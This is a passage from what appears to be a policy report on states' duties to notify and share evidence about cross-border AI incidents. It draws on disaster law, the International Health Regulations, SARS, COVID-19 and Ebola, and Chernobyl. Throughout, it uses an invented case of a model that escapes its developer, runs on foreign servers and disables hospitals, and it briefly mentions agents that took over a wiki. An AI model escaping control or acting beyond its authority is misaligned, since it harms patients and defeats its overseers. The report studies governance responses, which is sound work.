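State A or State B would reply that fumes kill crops because of their chemistry, whereas a harmful command travels along a cable much as a harmless one does. On this view, the harm comes from the information in the signal and how the hospitals built their systems, and no natural law connects running a model with losing patient records. The commission's examples, such as reservoirs, reactors and oil spills, fit this reading better.

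State C seems to have the better argument when a model has escaped its developer's control and people are injured, but a government that didn't want to notify anyone could make a reasonable case against it. The articles fit other AI incidents less well. If a thief steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals, a human decision comes between the activity and the harm, as when the owner of a stockpile goes to war. If a model spreads false stories before an election, there may be no physical harm at all. The breach of the Medicare statistics portal would probably fail an earlier test, that the harm be "significant", by which the commission means a real and measurable detriment to something like health, industry or property. The articles would clearly cover a chemical leak that an AI system caused by mismanaging a plant, but the AI's involvement would make no difference.

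If an incident falls outside the articles because it has no physical consequences, the state may still have to give a warning, since the principle in the Corfu Channel case has no such limit. That principle is much vaguer than the articles, however, and does not specify what a warning must contain or whether a danger inside a computer network counts.

Which state the articles would bind depends on what counts as the hazardous activity. Where two states have competing jurisdiction over an activity, the commission gives priority to the state where it takes place. The duty to notify therefore falls on State B, which knows little about the model, if the activity is the copy running on rented servers, and on State A if it is developing the model and keeping it secure. State C would be wise to write to both, since either could have the duty.

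### What an origin state may keep secret

Article 14 lets an origin state withhold information that is vital to its national security, would reveal industrial secrets, or concerns intellectual property. An AI developer could plausibly claim protection for a model's weights, training methods and security arrangements. The state must still cooperate in good faith and give as much information as it can, including a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of harm that others may face.

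The commission calls this a narrow exception and ties it to three duties: to provide information before a state authorises a hazardous activity, to provide it while the activity continues, and to inform the public. It does not mention the emergency duty in Article 17, so an origin state could not use the exception to hide that an emergency had happened. The state might still use it to withhold some details, since the wording of Article 14 is not limited to the three duties. This would do limited harm, because State C could protect its hospitals without seeing the weights.

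### The law applied to the invented case

The table assumes that States A, B and C have no special treaty on AI incidents. It omits the actions of companies because sovereignty and non-intervention bind states.

| Step | Action | Forbidden? | Related duties and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | State C monitors its own hospital networks | No | None towards States A and B |
| Notification | State C asks States A and B what they know | No | State B must warn of a danger it knows of on its territory; State A probably must too |
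| Sharing evidence | State C asks for server logs and details of the model | No | States A and B may withhold some secrets, and their duty to share the rest is uncertain |
| Sharing evidence | State C publishes its evidence and names the developer | No | State C may have promised a source confidentiality |
| Verification | State C threatens tariffs unless State B admits inspectors | Probably not | The threat may break a trade agreement |
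| Verification | State C's officials enter the data centre without State B's consent | Yes | A wish to secure evidence is no defence |
| Assistance | State A offers engineers | No | State C may refuse |
| Assistance | State A sends officials into State C's hospitals without consent | Yes | Good intentions do not replace consent |
| Containment | State C blocks the traffic and disconnects its hospitals | No | None towards States A and B |
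| Containment | State C asks State B to shut the servers down | No | State B must take reasonable steps once it knows |
| Containment | State C disables the copy on State B's servers remotely | Disputed | State C may have an excuse in an extreme case |

The entry is disputed because governments disagree. Some treat any unauthorised access to a computer on their territory as a breach of sovereignty, others require damage or a similar effect, and Britain does not accept that such a rule currently exists. Even if the operation was unlawful, State C might justify it as a countermeasure (an otherwise unlawful act meant to end another state's breach) or plead necessity on the grounds that it faced grave and imminent danger.

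The threat of tariffs is the other doubtful case. State B may normally decide freely whether to admit foreign inspectors, so the first element of the Nicaragua test is present, and the argument would be about coercion. The 1970 declaration's ban on coercive economic measures favours State B, but the court's finding on the embargo favours State C. State C would have a better case if it demanded only what State B already owed it, such as reasonable steps against the servers, since a state is not free to ignore its obligations.

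Most of what State C would do in the first two days is therefore lawful. The law does much less to oblige others to respond. State A can lawfully decline most of a request for the model's technical details, and its sovereignty is one reason State C cannot then take them without its consent. Such refusals can prevent an inspection entirely, though they only slow containment.

A private visit avoids part of the difficulty. If the cloud company invites the developer's engineers to examine the servers, no foreign government is exercising its powers in State B. State B could still forbid the visit under its own law. But if it does not object, the two companies could settle the matter faster than two foreign ministries could.

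### Doctrine beyond the law

When China objects to acts that the Nicaragua test allows, it draws on the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, from its 1954 treaty with India on trade with Tibet. One of the five, mutual non-interference in each other's internal affairs, is not limited to coercive acts. Chinese officials regularly describe foreign criticism of their policies in Hong Kong or Xinjiang as interference, though criticism alone does not force China to do anything. They could easily respond the same way to a public accusation that a Chinese company was hiding an AI incident.

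The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) also treats non-interference as a founding principle, and its members usually prefer private persuasion to public pressure. Cyclone Nargis tested this practice when it struck Myanmar, an ASEAN member, on 2 May 2008 and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. The military government accepted some foreign supplies but kept out most foreign relief workers for about three weeks. American ships waited offshore with helicopters and supplies. Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, proposed that the UN Security Council authorise deliveries without the government's consent, but China and other states opposed the idea.

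ASEAN's foreign ministers met in Singapore on 19 May, and Myanmar agreed to let the organisation lead the relief effort. Four days later Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general, met Myanmar's ruler, Than Shwe, who agreed to admit relief workers of all nationalities. ASEAN, the UN and the government then set up a joint group that coordinated the work and helped foreign staff get visas. The American ships left in early June, still without permission to deliver their supplies.

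Myanmar had the legal right to refuse entry to foreign officials, but an offer of strictly humanitarian aid was never an unlawful intervention. Between early and late May, Myanmar's rights stayed the same, while who was asking for access and who would lead the workers changed. This suggests that the obstacle was largely political. It is harder to say how much doctrine contributed, because the government feared foreign attempts to remove it and was holding a referendum on a new constitution that month.

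A similar broker might help with an AI incident. State C might not let State A's engineers into its medical networks but might accept the same engineers if a regional organisation or a trusted third country sent them. Three weeks would be far too long to wait, however, so the broker would need an agreement with both sides before the incident.

### China and the United States on AI

China has applied its doctrine directly to AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called on countries to respect one another's sovereignty when supplying AI products abroad and opposed using AI to intervene in other countries' internal affairs. In July 2026 it submitted a position paper to a UN forum on information technology security. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, describes the paper as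 a call for equal AI sovereignty.

China also supports a larger role for the UN. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. This fits China's view of sovereignty as long as the UN works by consensus, because any government can then block a rule it dislikes. China might be much less willing to accept UN inspectors at a Chinese laboratory.

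The United States uses sovereignty to argue against a larger UN role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that his country "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, as Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports. In a statement that year to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security, the United States again rejected centralised control and said that "AI governance must respect national sovereignty". It added that it was ready to work with other countries on innovation.

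This departed from earlier American policy. The Biden administration had joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The same analysis finds that China's position stayed broadly consistent over the period.

Neither government has visibly changed course since 2025. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, offered other countries "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to new technology instead of building every part of it at home. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the administration again rejected a global framework at the same event. On 19 November, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents had become public, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders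 in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), he also said AI had some bad elements that needed very careful management.

Six days later a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, Russia sponsored the draft. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union both objected. The vote is a poor measure of attitudes to sovereignty. The EU has given its own AI Office power over foreign companies, so it can hardly object to supranational regulation in general. The draft concerned the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, and a government could oppose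 that while favouring a duty to report incidents.

American officials have objected to international bodies that would control AI, and Chinese officials have objected to the use of AI against other countries' political systems. Neither objection obviously covers warning another government about a runaway model, so both governments could accept a duty to notify without contradicting what they have said, particularly if they sent messages directly to each other. An international inspectorate would be much harder to reconcile with the American position, and probably with the Chinese one in practice.

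Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, tries to meet this kind of objection by proposing few binding rules. The rules would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and misuse of those systems for biological, cyber or military harm, leaving nearly everything else to each state. He argues that a country gives up no meaningful freedom when it agrees to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development. His argument is persuasive about the outcomes, which no government wants. Governments are more likely to disagree about who decides that a particular system poses such a danger, and a state that distrusts international bodies will want to decide for itself.

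## How far do the International Health Regulations make a state reveal an outbreak?

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, require a state to report a dangerous outbreak quickly and answer questions about it. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can then declare an international emergency even if that state objects. However, the regulations don't give foreign investigators the right to enter a country without its consent.

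### SARS and the old list of diseases

The regulations of 1969 covered six diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus, according to Scoop's *UN Health Assembly Approves New Regulations for Public Health Emergencies* (2005). By 2002 only the first three remained on the list. That November, people in Guangdong, in southern China, began falling ill with a severe pneumonia that doctors had not seen before, later named severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Because the disease was not on the list, the regulations did not oblige China to report it.

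China first reported the SARS outbreak to the WHO on 11 February 2003, 87 days after the first known case and after the WHO had asked about rumours. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, where other guests caught the virus and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. A WHO team that reached Beijing in late March had to wait until early April for permission to visit Guangdong. Meanwhile a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that military hospitals in Beijing were treating far more SARS patients than the government admitted. On 20 April the government raised its case count for Beijing from 37 to more than 300 and dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. SARS infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774.

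The WHO's members adopted new regulations in May 2005, and these entered into force on 15 June 2007, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* from Bahrain's Ministry of Health. The main change was that states must now report any event that might become an international emergency, including events with no identified cause, instead of relying on a closed list of diseases.

### What must a state report?

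Article 3 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2005) affirms that states have "the sovereign right to legislate" on health, but adds that they should uphold the purpose of the regulations when they do so. The article protects a state's choice of health policy, such as whether to close schools, but does not exempt the state from the duties in later articles. A government that accepts those duties has used its sovereignty to limit what it may keep secret, much as the Permanent Court described in 1923.

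Each state must name a National Focal Point, an office the WHO can reach at any hour, and confirm the office's contact details every year. Clinics and local authorities report unusual illness or deaths upwards, and the national government assesses the reports. If an event may be an international emergency, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. It must then keep sending timely and accurate information, including, where possible, laboratory results, case and death counts, and the measures it has taken.

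The 24-hour deadline for notification begins only when the assessment ends. Annex 1 requires every state to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but Article 6, which contains the duty to notify, sets no time limit for the assessment. A slow or reluctant ministry can therefore delay the deadline by continuing to study the case.

Annex 2 contains the test that a state must apply. A single case of any of four diseases requires notification whatever the circumstances, as a WHO brief explains. The four are smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For cholera, Ebola and several other diseases, and for any other event that might concern other countries, the state must answer four questions:

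1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO. Otherwise it need not do so yet, but it should reassess when it has more information, according to the flowchart in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*. The fourth question is unusual because it makes the prospect of a penalty a reason to report. The answer can be yes because foreign officials or international media have asked for more information. Annex 2 counts such enquiries as evidence that the outbreak concerns other countries, although they might be an affront under a strict doctrine of non-interference.

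### Ebola in 2026

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how the test works. Four health workers died within four days, and on 15 May 2026 a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the cause as Bundibugyo virus, one of several viruses that cause Ebola disease. According to the WHO, Uganda confirmed two imported cases on 15 and 16 May.

Before the laboratory result, the Congolese authorities had a cluster of deaths with no confirmed cause. They had not identified any of the four diseases that always require notification, so they would have turned to the questions in Annex 2. The first asks whether the public health impact is serious, and the answer was yes because Annex 2 lists cases among health staff as a sign of high impact. The second asks whether the event is unusual or unexpected, and the answer was also yes as long as the cause was unknown. The state therefore had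 grounds to notify before it knew that the disease was Ebola.

After the laboratory result, the state clearly had to apply the test, because Ebola is on the list of diseases that always require it. Uganda's imported cases then showed that the answer to the third question, on the risk of international spread, was yes. The answer to the fourth, on the risk of travel or trade restrictions, was never in much doubt, since earlier Ebola outbreaks had led to travel restrictions.

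Both governments announced the outbreak on 15 May, and the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency on 17 May. In his declaration, quoted in News First's *WHO Declares Ebola Public Health Emergency in DRC* (2026), he mentions that he had consulted the affected states. His committee of outside experts first met on 19 May, according to the WHO. The regulations let him declare an emergency before the committee meets if he and the affected states agree that there is one, because he then needs the committee mainly for advice on what to recommend.

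The outbreak was disclosed quickly but probably detected late. *WHO declares DRC-Uganda Ebola outbreak a global health emergency* (Mishra and Khushi, 2026) reports 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths by the time of the declaration. These numbers suggest that the virus had been spreading for some time before anyone tested for it. A duty to notify doesn't shorten that delay unless the state also has clinics and laboratories that can recognise the disease.

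Prompt notification also does not guarantee containment. Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo announced the Ebola outbreak on the same day. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July. But WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 2 December, and lists insecurity, scarce resources and displacement among the obstacles.

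### What can the WHO do if a state says nothing?

Under Article 9, the WHO may use reports from doctors, journalists, other governments or anyone else. If other states find evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller, they must tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. Before acting on an unofficial report, the WHO must ask the state concerned to verify it. Article 10 gives that state 24 hours to acknowledge the request and supply whatever public health information it has.

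The regulations define "verification" narrowly, as information from the state itself "confirming the status of an event". The WHO may compare the state's answer with other evidence, but it cannot demand to see a hospital's records or take its own samples. It must offer to help assess the outbreak, possibly by supporting an on-site investigation, but the state may refuse.

If the state refuses and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other governments. The 2005 text said "may", and the 2024 amendments changed this to "should". The WHO used nearly all of this power in September 2019, after it heard unofficially of a suspected Ebola death in Tanzania. The government denied that there was any Ebola but would not share its clinical data or send samples for a second test, and the WHO said so publicly. Tanzania summoned the WHO's representative to explain herself. The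 WHO never obtained the samples, but other countries learned of the suspicion and some warned their travellers.

Article 11 gives states some protection in return for reporting. When a state reports an outbreak to the WHO, the WHO generally does not share the information with other governments until, for example, it confirms international spread, declares an emergency, or finds that the state cannot control the outbreak. On the article's wording, this protection does not cover unofficial reports about the state, so a government that expects the news to leak has a reason to report first.

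The director-general's strongest power is to declare a public health emergency of international concern. He first consults the affected state. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, he takes the advice of the Emergency Committee and makes the decision himself. The state may present its case to the committee but may not postpone the meeting, according to a Council of the European Union copy of the 2024 amendments. A declaration draws attention and money, and lets him issue temporary recommendations. These are not binding, so he still cannot order a state to admit investigators or publish its data.

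### Has reporting become faster?

Emily Chan and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, examined outbreaks that the WHO reported between 1996 and 2009. They estimated when each outbreak began, when it was discovered and when it was first reported publicly. The median time from start to discovery fell from 29.5 days in 1996 to 13.5 days in 2009, and the median time from start to public report fell from 40 days to 19.

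The study found a gradual improvement over the whole period, most of it before the new rules entered into force in 2007. The internet was also spreading news of outbreaks in those years, so it would be wrong to credit the regulations with all of the improvement. The figures count from the start of the outbreak, not from when a government learned of it, so they reflect both how quickly outbreaks were detected and how willing governments were to disclose them. They do show that public warnings came sooner over time, at least for outbreaks in the WHO's records.

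### COVID-19

The outbreak in Wuhan in late 2019 was the kind of event the 2005 rules were meant to catch, and like SARS, it began in China.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals internal notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, which leak online |
| 31 December | The commission publishes a bulletin on 27 cases, and the WHO finds it on the internet |
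| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China for verification |
| 3 January | China replies and reports 44 cases |
| 5 January | A team in Shanghai under Zhang Yongzhen finishes sequencing the virus; the WHO publishes its first outbreak report |
| 11 January | Zhang's team makes the genome public without waiting for official permission; China shares sequences officially the next day |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
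| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people; a WHO team starts a two-day visit to Wuhan |
| 22–23 January | The WHO's Emergency Committee is divided, and the director-general does not declare an emergency |
| 30 January | He declares one, with cases in 18 other countries |
| 16–24 February | A joint mission of 25 Chinese and foreign experts visits several Chinese cities |
| January–February 2021 | Foreign experts spend four weeks in Wuhan studying the origin of the virus, the first two in quarantine |
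| July 2021 | China rejects the WHO's plan for a second phase of that study |

China probably had a duty to notify the WHO by 31 December 2019. Seven of the 27 patients in the Wuhan bulletin were seriously ill and nobody knew the cause, which meets the first two criteria in Annex 2, that an event is serious and that it is unusual or unexpected. The bulletin was public, but it was not a notification to the WHO. Chinese officials have since defended their conduct as prompt, and it was prompt compared with their response to SARS. China replied to the WHO on 3 January, about a month after the first known patients fell ill, whereas its first report of SARS took 87 days.

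The use of unofficial reports worked well, because the WHO didn't have to wait for Beijing to notify it. China replied to the request for verification in about two days, although the regulations allow only one day. But Chinese authorities chose what the reply included. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week before China released it. In early January the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish findings without approval. Authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after his team released the sequence.

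Local officials also kept the reported number of cases low. Wuhan reported no new cases for several days in mid-January, during the province's annual political meetings. The police had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who warned colleagues about the disease. Wuhan's mayor later said on state television that a local government could release such information only with authorisation from above. Domestic secrecy and political incentives kept information from Chinese citizens as much as from foreign governments.

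In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO had set up at its members' request, judged that the director-general could have declared an emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before he did. It also described February 2020 as a lost month, in which many governments outside China watched the virus spread and did little. China's silence cannot explain their inaction, because the genome, the lockdown of Wuhan and the emergency declaration were all public by then.

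The panel concluded that the regulations slowed the WHO down more than they helped it. It recommended letting the WHO publish information about a possible pandemic without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice, with access to the relevant sites and samples. It also proposed standing visas for epidemic experts. Governments included none of these powers in the amendments they adopted three years later.

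### Would a right of entry have helped?

The cases went wrong for different reasons, and a right of entry would have solved only some of them.

| Case | Main obstacle | Would a right of entry have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| SARS, first 87 days | No duty to report a new disease, and domestic secrecy | Little: few outsiders knew where to look |
| SARS, March–April 2003 | Hidden patients in Beijing and slow permission to visit Guangdong | Yes |
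| Suspected Ebola in Tanzania, 2019 | Refusal to share data and samples | Yes, if it covered samples |
| COVID-19, December 2019 | Slow recognition and reluctant local officials | Little |
| COVID-19, 1–20 January 2020 | Official control over results and case counts | Probably |
| COVID-19, 22–30 January 2020 | Hesitation at the WHO | No |
| Origin of COVID-19, since 2021 | Refusal of raw data and further visits | Yes, if it covered records |
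| Ebola, 2026 | Late detection | No |

The study of COVID-19's origin provides the strongest argument for a right of entry. Members of the 2021 team said that China had given them summaries but not the raw data on 174 early patients. Tedros acknowledged the team's difficulty in getting data, and 14 governments complained publicly about delays and missing access. A notification deadline would not have produced those records. But the dispute was about the cause of a pandemic already a year old, so entry would have done more to prevent another pandemic than to stop the current one.

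The argument is weaker for early January 2020. Investigators with free access to Wuhan's hospitals might have found infected nurses and doctors, and so proof that the virus spread between people, well before 20 January. But they could have used a right of entry only after hearing of the outbreak, and they would have needed honest answers from local doctors whom the authorities had told to keep quiet. A WHO team visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January, and the next day WHO's Emergency Committee still could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency.

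The table omits fear of economic loss because it is a motive, and governments rarely admit to it. This fear could have motivated any of the refusals and some of the slow assessments. The clearest evidence is what other countries did to those that reported promptly.

### The penalty for openness

On 24 November 2021 South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus to the WHO. Its scientists had found the variant quickly because the country had an unusually good sequencing network. The next day Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. The WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November, and the United States announced restrictions on eight southern African countries the same day. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in detecting variants.

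The bans came too late to keep Omicron out. Dutch scientists soon found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. The bans also disrupted deliveries of the chemicals that South African laboratories needed to track the variant. A short ban can fairly be defended on the grounds that governments could not have known on 25 November that the bans were too late, and that a few weeks' delay can save lives while hospitals prepare. Keeping restrictions on one region is harder to defend when the variant is already spreading in countries that face none. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December, and the United States at the end of the month.

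The regulations try to discourage travel and trade bans against states that report outbreaks. Under Article 43, a state that goes beyond the WHO's recommendations and significantly interferes with travel or trade must explain its scientific reasons to the WHO, which can ask it to reconsider. The WHO cannot lift a ban or make anyone pay compensation, so a state's duty to report is much firmer than its protection when it does.

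The same complaint was made again in June 2026. After Uganda announced its Ebola cases, the United States sharply limited official travel to the west of the country, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026). On a visit to Kampala, Tedros asked countries with restrictions to reconsider them. He said Uganda was reporting openly, and that the measures hurt its economy and did little to stop the disease.

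Concern about economic harm to affected countries can also influence the WHO. It declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency on 8 August 2014, more than four months after Guinea had confirmed the disease. Internal documents that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that senior officials worried a declaration might anger the affected countries and damage their economies. Such concerns could weigh against an early declaration even if no government invoked sovereignty.

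Nobody has measured how many outbreaks governments have hidden for fear of a ban, because successful concealment leaves no record. South Africa reported a new COVID-19 variant and Uganda reported Ebola, although both could easily have foreseen that other countries might impose bans. Both have strong scientific communities with close links abroad, so concealment might have failed anyway. Poorer or more closed countries may be more willing to hide an outbreak.

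### The amendments of 2024

The WHO's members adopted many amendments to the regulations on 1 June 2024, and these took effect on 19 September 2025. The amended text applies to 182 of the 196 parties, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page. States did not have to ratify the amendments, because the regulations use an unusually strong procedure in which an amendment binds every state that does not reject it in time.

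The new text adds a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely or at high risk of doing so, threatens to overwhelm health systems and needs a coordinated international response. The director-general did not apply it to the Ebola outbreak of 2026. Annex 2 now also explicitly requires a state to apply the test to clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause. This wording would have covered the Wuhan outbreak exactly, though the old text already covered it in general terms.

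The 2024 amendments changed little about disclosure. In *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci (2025) contrast the 2005 revision, which concentrated on detection and alerts, with the 2024 one, which put fairness and solidarity first. A new committee will help states carry out the rules, but under the amended text its role is "facilitative and consultative in nature only". According to South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, the amendments give the WHO no new powers.

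The final Article 6 also leaves out a proposed limit on how long a state can take to assess an event before the 24-hour deadline starts. A compilation from PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, shows that the United States, India and New Zealand wanted the article to require an assessment within 48 hours of the Focal Point receiving the relevant information. Russia and Malaysia proposed a very similar rule. States that agree on little else were willing to accept a firm deadline, which suggests that they did not see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

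In July 2025 the United States rejected the whole package, according to the Reuters report *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (Aboulenein, 2025), which Mutu Pelayanan Kesehatan republished. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that the rejection protected American sovereignty. The report correctly noted that the text of the amendments leaves health policy to national governments and contains nothing that overrides sovereignty. The two secretaries might still object on principle to a system that binds states to amendments if they stay silent, but that system is older than these amendments, and the US rejection showed that a state can easily opt out.

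The rejection leaves the earlier version in force for the United States, including the duty to notify within 24 hours of assessment. The country's departure from the WHO took effect in January 2026, but it may still be a party to the regulations, because a state can be a party without being a WHO member. The WHO still lists 196 parties on its page. Either way, American officials have less contact with the organisation that would receive their reports and pass on those from other countries.

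### The Pandemic Agreement and the price of samples

The regulations require a state to share information, but they do not clearly require it to hand over samples of a pathogen. Indonesia exploited this gap around the beginning of 2007, when it stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories. It had learned that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. Its health minister claimed sovereignty over viruses found on Indonesian territory. In this case a sovereignty claim did obstruct the sharing of evidence, though Indonesia used it to bargain for vaccines and not to hide an outbreak. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a system under which companies that use shared influenza samples provide money or products in return.

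The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly (the WHO's governing body) adopted on 20 May 2025, extends this bargain to other pathogens with pandemic potential. States would share samples and genetic data quickly. According to the report republished by Mutu Pelayanan Kesehatan, participating manufacturers would aim to set aside a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests for the WHO, so that poorer countries get a share. The agreement gives the WHO's staff no authority to direct or change national laws and policies, or to require measures such as travel bans, vaccination or lockdowns. The drafters added this clause to answer widespread claims that the WHO would gain such powers.

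The agreement is not in force. Governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on samples and benefits, and 60 of them must then ratify it. They missed their first target for the annex, May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were still negotiating what a state must do after it detects a pathogen and which laboratories and databases should take part. The new target is the assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

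Disagreement over exchanging pathogen samples for medicines is now the main thing delaying the pandemic agreement, even though governments spent years reassuring each other about sovereignty. Sovereignty had more influence on what the negotiators left out. States could have given investigators the access that the Independent Panel recommended, but they chose not to, even though they had just lived through a pandemic.

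### What carries over to AI?

Much of the procedure could apply to AI incidents because it doesn't depend on biology. Governments could name offices that answer at any hour and agree to report an AI incident before they know its cause. They could also let an international body act on reports from researchers or journalists and require the government concerned to reply within a day. Unofficial reports would matter for AI too, since outsiders found the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Reporting criteria could be modelled on Annex 2, but whoever wrote them would have to decide what counts as a serious or unusual AI incident.

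The time limits would need to be much shorter. In the invented case, State A's government learns the cause at hour 30. If it took 48 hours to assess the incident and another 24 to notify, State C would hear at hour 102, more than two days after its hospitals began turning emergency patients away. The route through unofficial reports would be faster. State C could tell the international body what it knew at hour 20, and if that body questioned State B at once, a first answer would be due by hour 44. But State B knows only about the servers, and the rule would not apply to the developer in State A, which has known since hour 4.

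This gap also exists for disease, but it is smaller. Doctors in most countries must report certain illnesses to the authorities, and patients usually turn up at many hospitals, so one institution that fails to report cannot hide an epidemic for long. With AI, the developer may be the only organisation that can recognise its model's behaviour. Governments would therefore need domestic laws requiring companies to report to them before a rule between states could work as the regulations do.

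The greatest difference between outbreaks and AI incidents is in the evidence available to other states. An infected traveller carries the virus, so a laboratory in Bangkok can study it without Beijing's permission. This limits how long a government can control the facts, and it explains why the WHO can manage, however imperfectly, without a right of entry. An AI system operating remotely leaves traces in its victims' logs, but the model stays on servers elsewhere. State C may know exactly what happened to its hospitals but be unable to find out what else the model can do, unless anyone can download the model's weights or a copy ends up on State C's own machines.

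Sharing a sample is also more dangerous and expensive when the sample is an AI model. A virus sample lets other countries develop tests and vaccines, and the country that sends it loses little except bargaining power. A copy of a model's weights gives the recipient the developer's main product and possibly the means to repeat the incident. A better equivalent of the viral genome would be a short technical description that lets others recognise and block the system, with details such as its network addresses, the flaws it exploits and examples of its behaviour. Developers could release this without giving up the model, and independent institutes could check some of it against victims' logs.

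Reporting an AI incident could hurt a state as much as reporting an outbreak. If State A reports that a model has escaped, other governments may ban the company's products, and its competitors will gain customers even if their own models are no safer. A ban could be more useful than the flight bans of 2021 if every copy of the model has the same weakness, but it wouldn't stop a copy already running on someone else's servers. Governments could agree in advance to keep early reports confidential, as under Article 11, and to limit any restrictions to the system involved. They could also offer technical help to the reporting state and company, so that both have something to gain from an early warning.

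## What changed for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl?

Early on 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours, but radioactive dust spread across borders, and two days later Sweden worked out from its own measurements that the dust probably came from a Soviet reactor.

### How Sweden found out

At about 10 a.m. on Monday 28 April, Sweden's radiation authority heard that monitors at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant had sounded an alarm as employees left. The plant evacuated all non-essential staff, but its reactors were working normally. A research centre about 200 km down the coast then reported abnormal radiation, and Finland and Denmark confirmed similar readings.

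Sweden's defence research institute had a network of air filters for detecting nuclear tests. After hearing about Forsmark at 12:15, the institute analysed a fresh filter from Stockholm. The proportions of different radioactive substances showed that a reactor had failed, and wind data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 13:00, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), the experts had ruled out Sweden's own reactors and listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

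The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish pressure, according to The Option Space. Radio Moscow broadcast a short statement that evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion. *Accident and immediate consequences*, a timeline by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, gives the time as 20:00. The statement, which UPI (1986) quoted, said that an accident had damaged a reactor, that those affected were receiving aid and that the government had set up a commission.

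Some Swedish instruments had recorded rising radiation on Sunday 27 April, but nobody began collecting the data systematically until Monday. An earlier warning would have given Sweden more time to protect its food supply. Outdoor radiation rose about a hundredfold near the town of Gävle, and where the grass was too contaminated, farmers had to keep dairy cows indoors.

### Two treaties in five months

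On 21 May 1986 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear safety and inspects civilian nuclear material, called for two treaties on nuclear accidents, one on notification and one on assistance. Experts from 62 states drafted them in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Soviet experts came to Vienna at the end of August and gave a detailed account of the accident. The IAEA's members adopted both treaties on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification treaty entered into force on 27 October and the assistance treaty on 26 February 1987.

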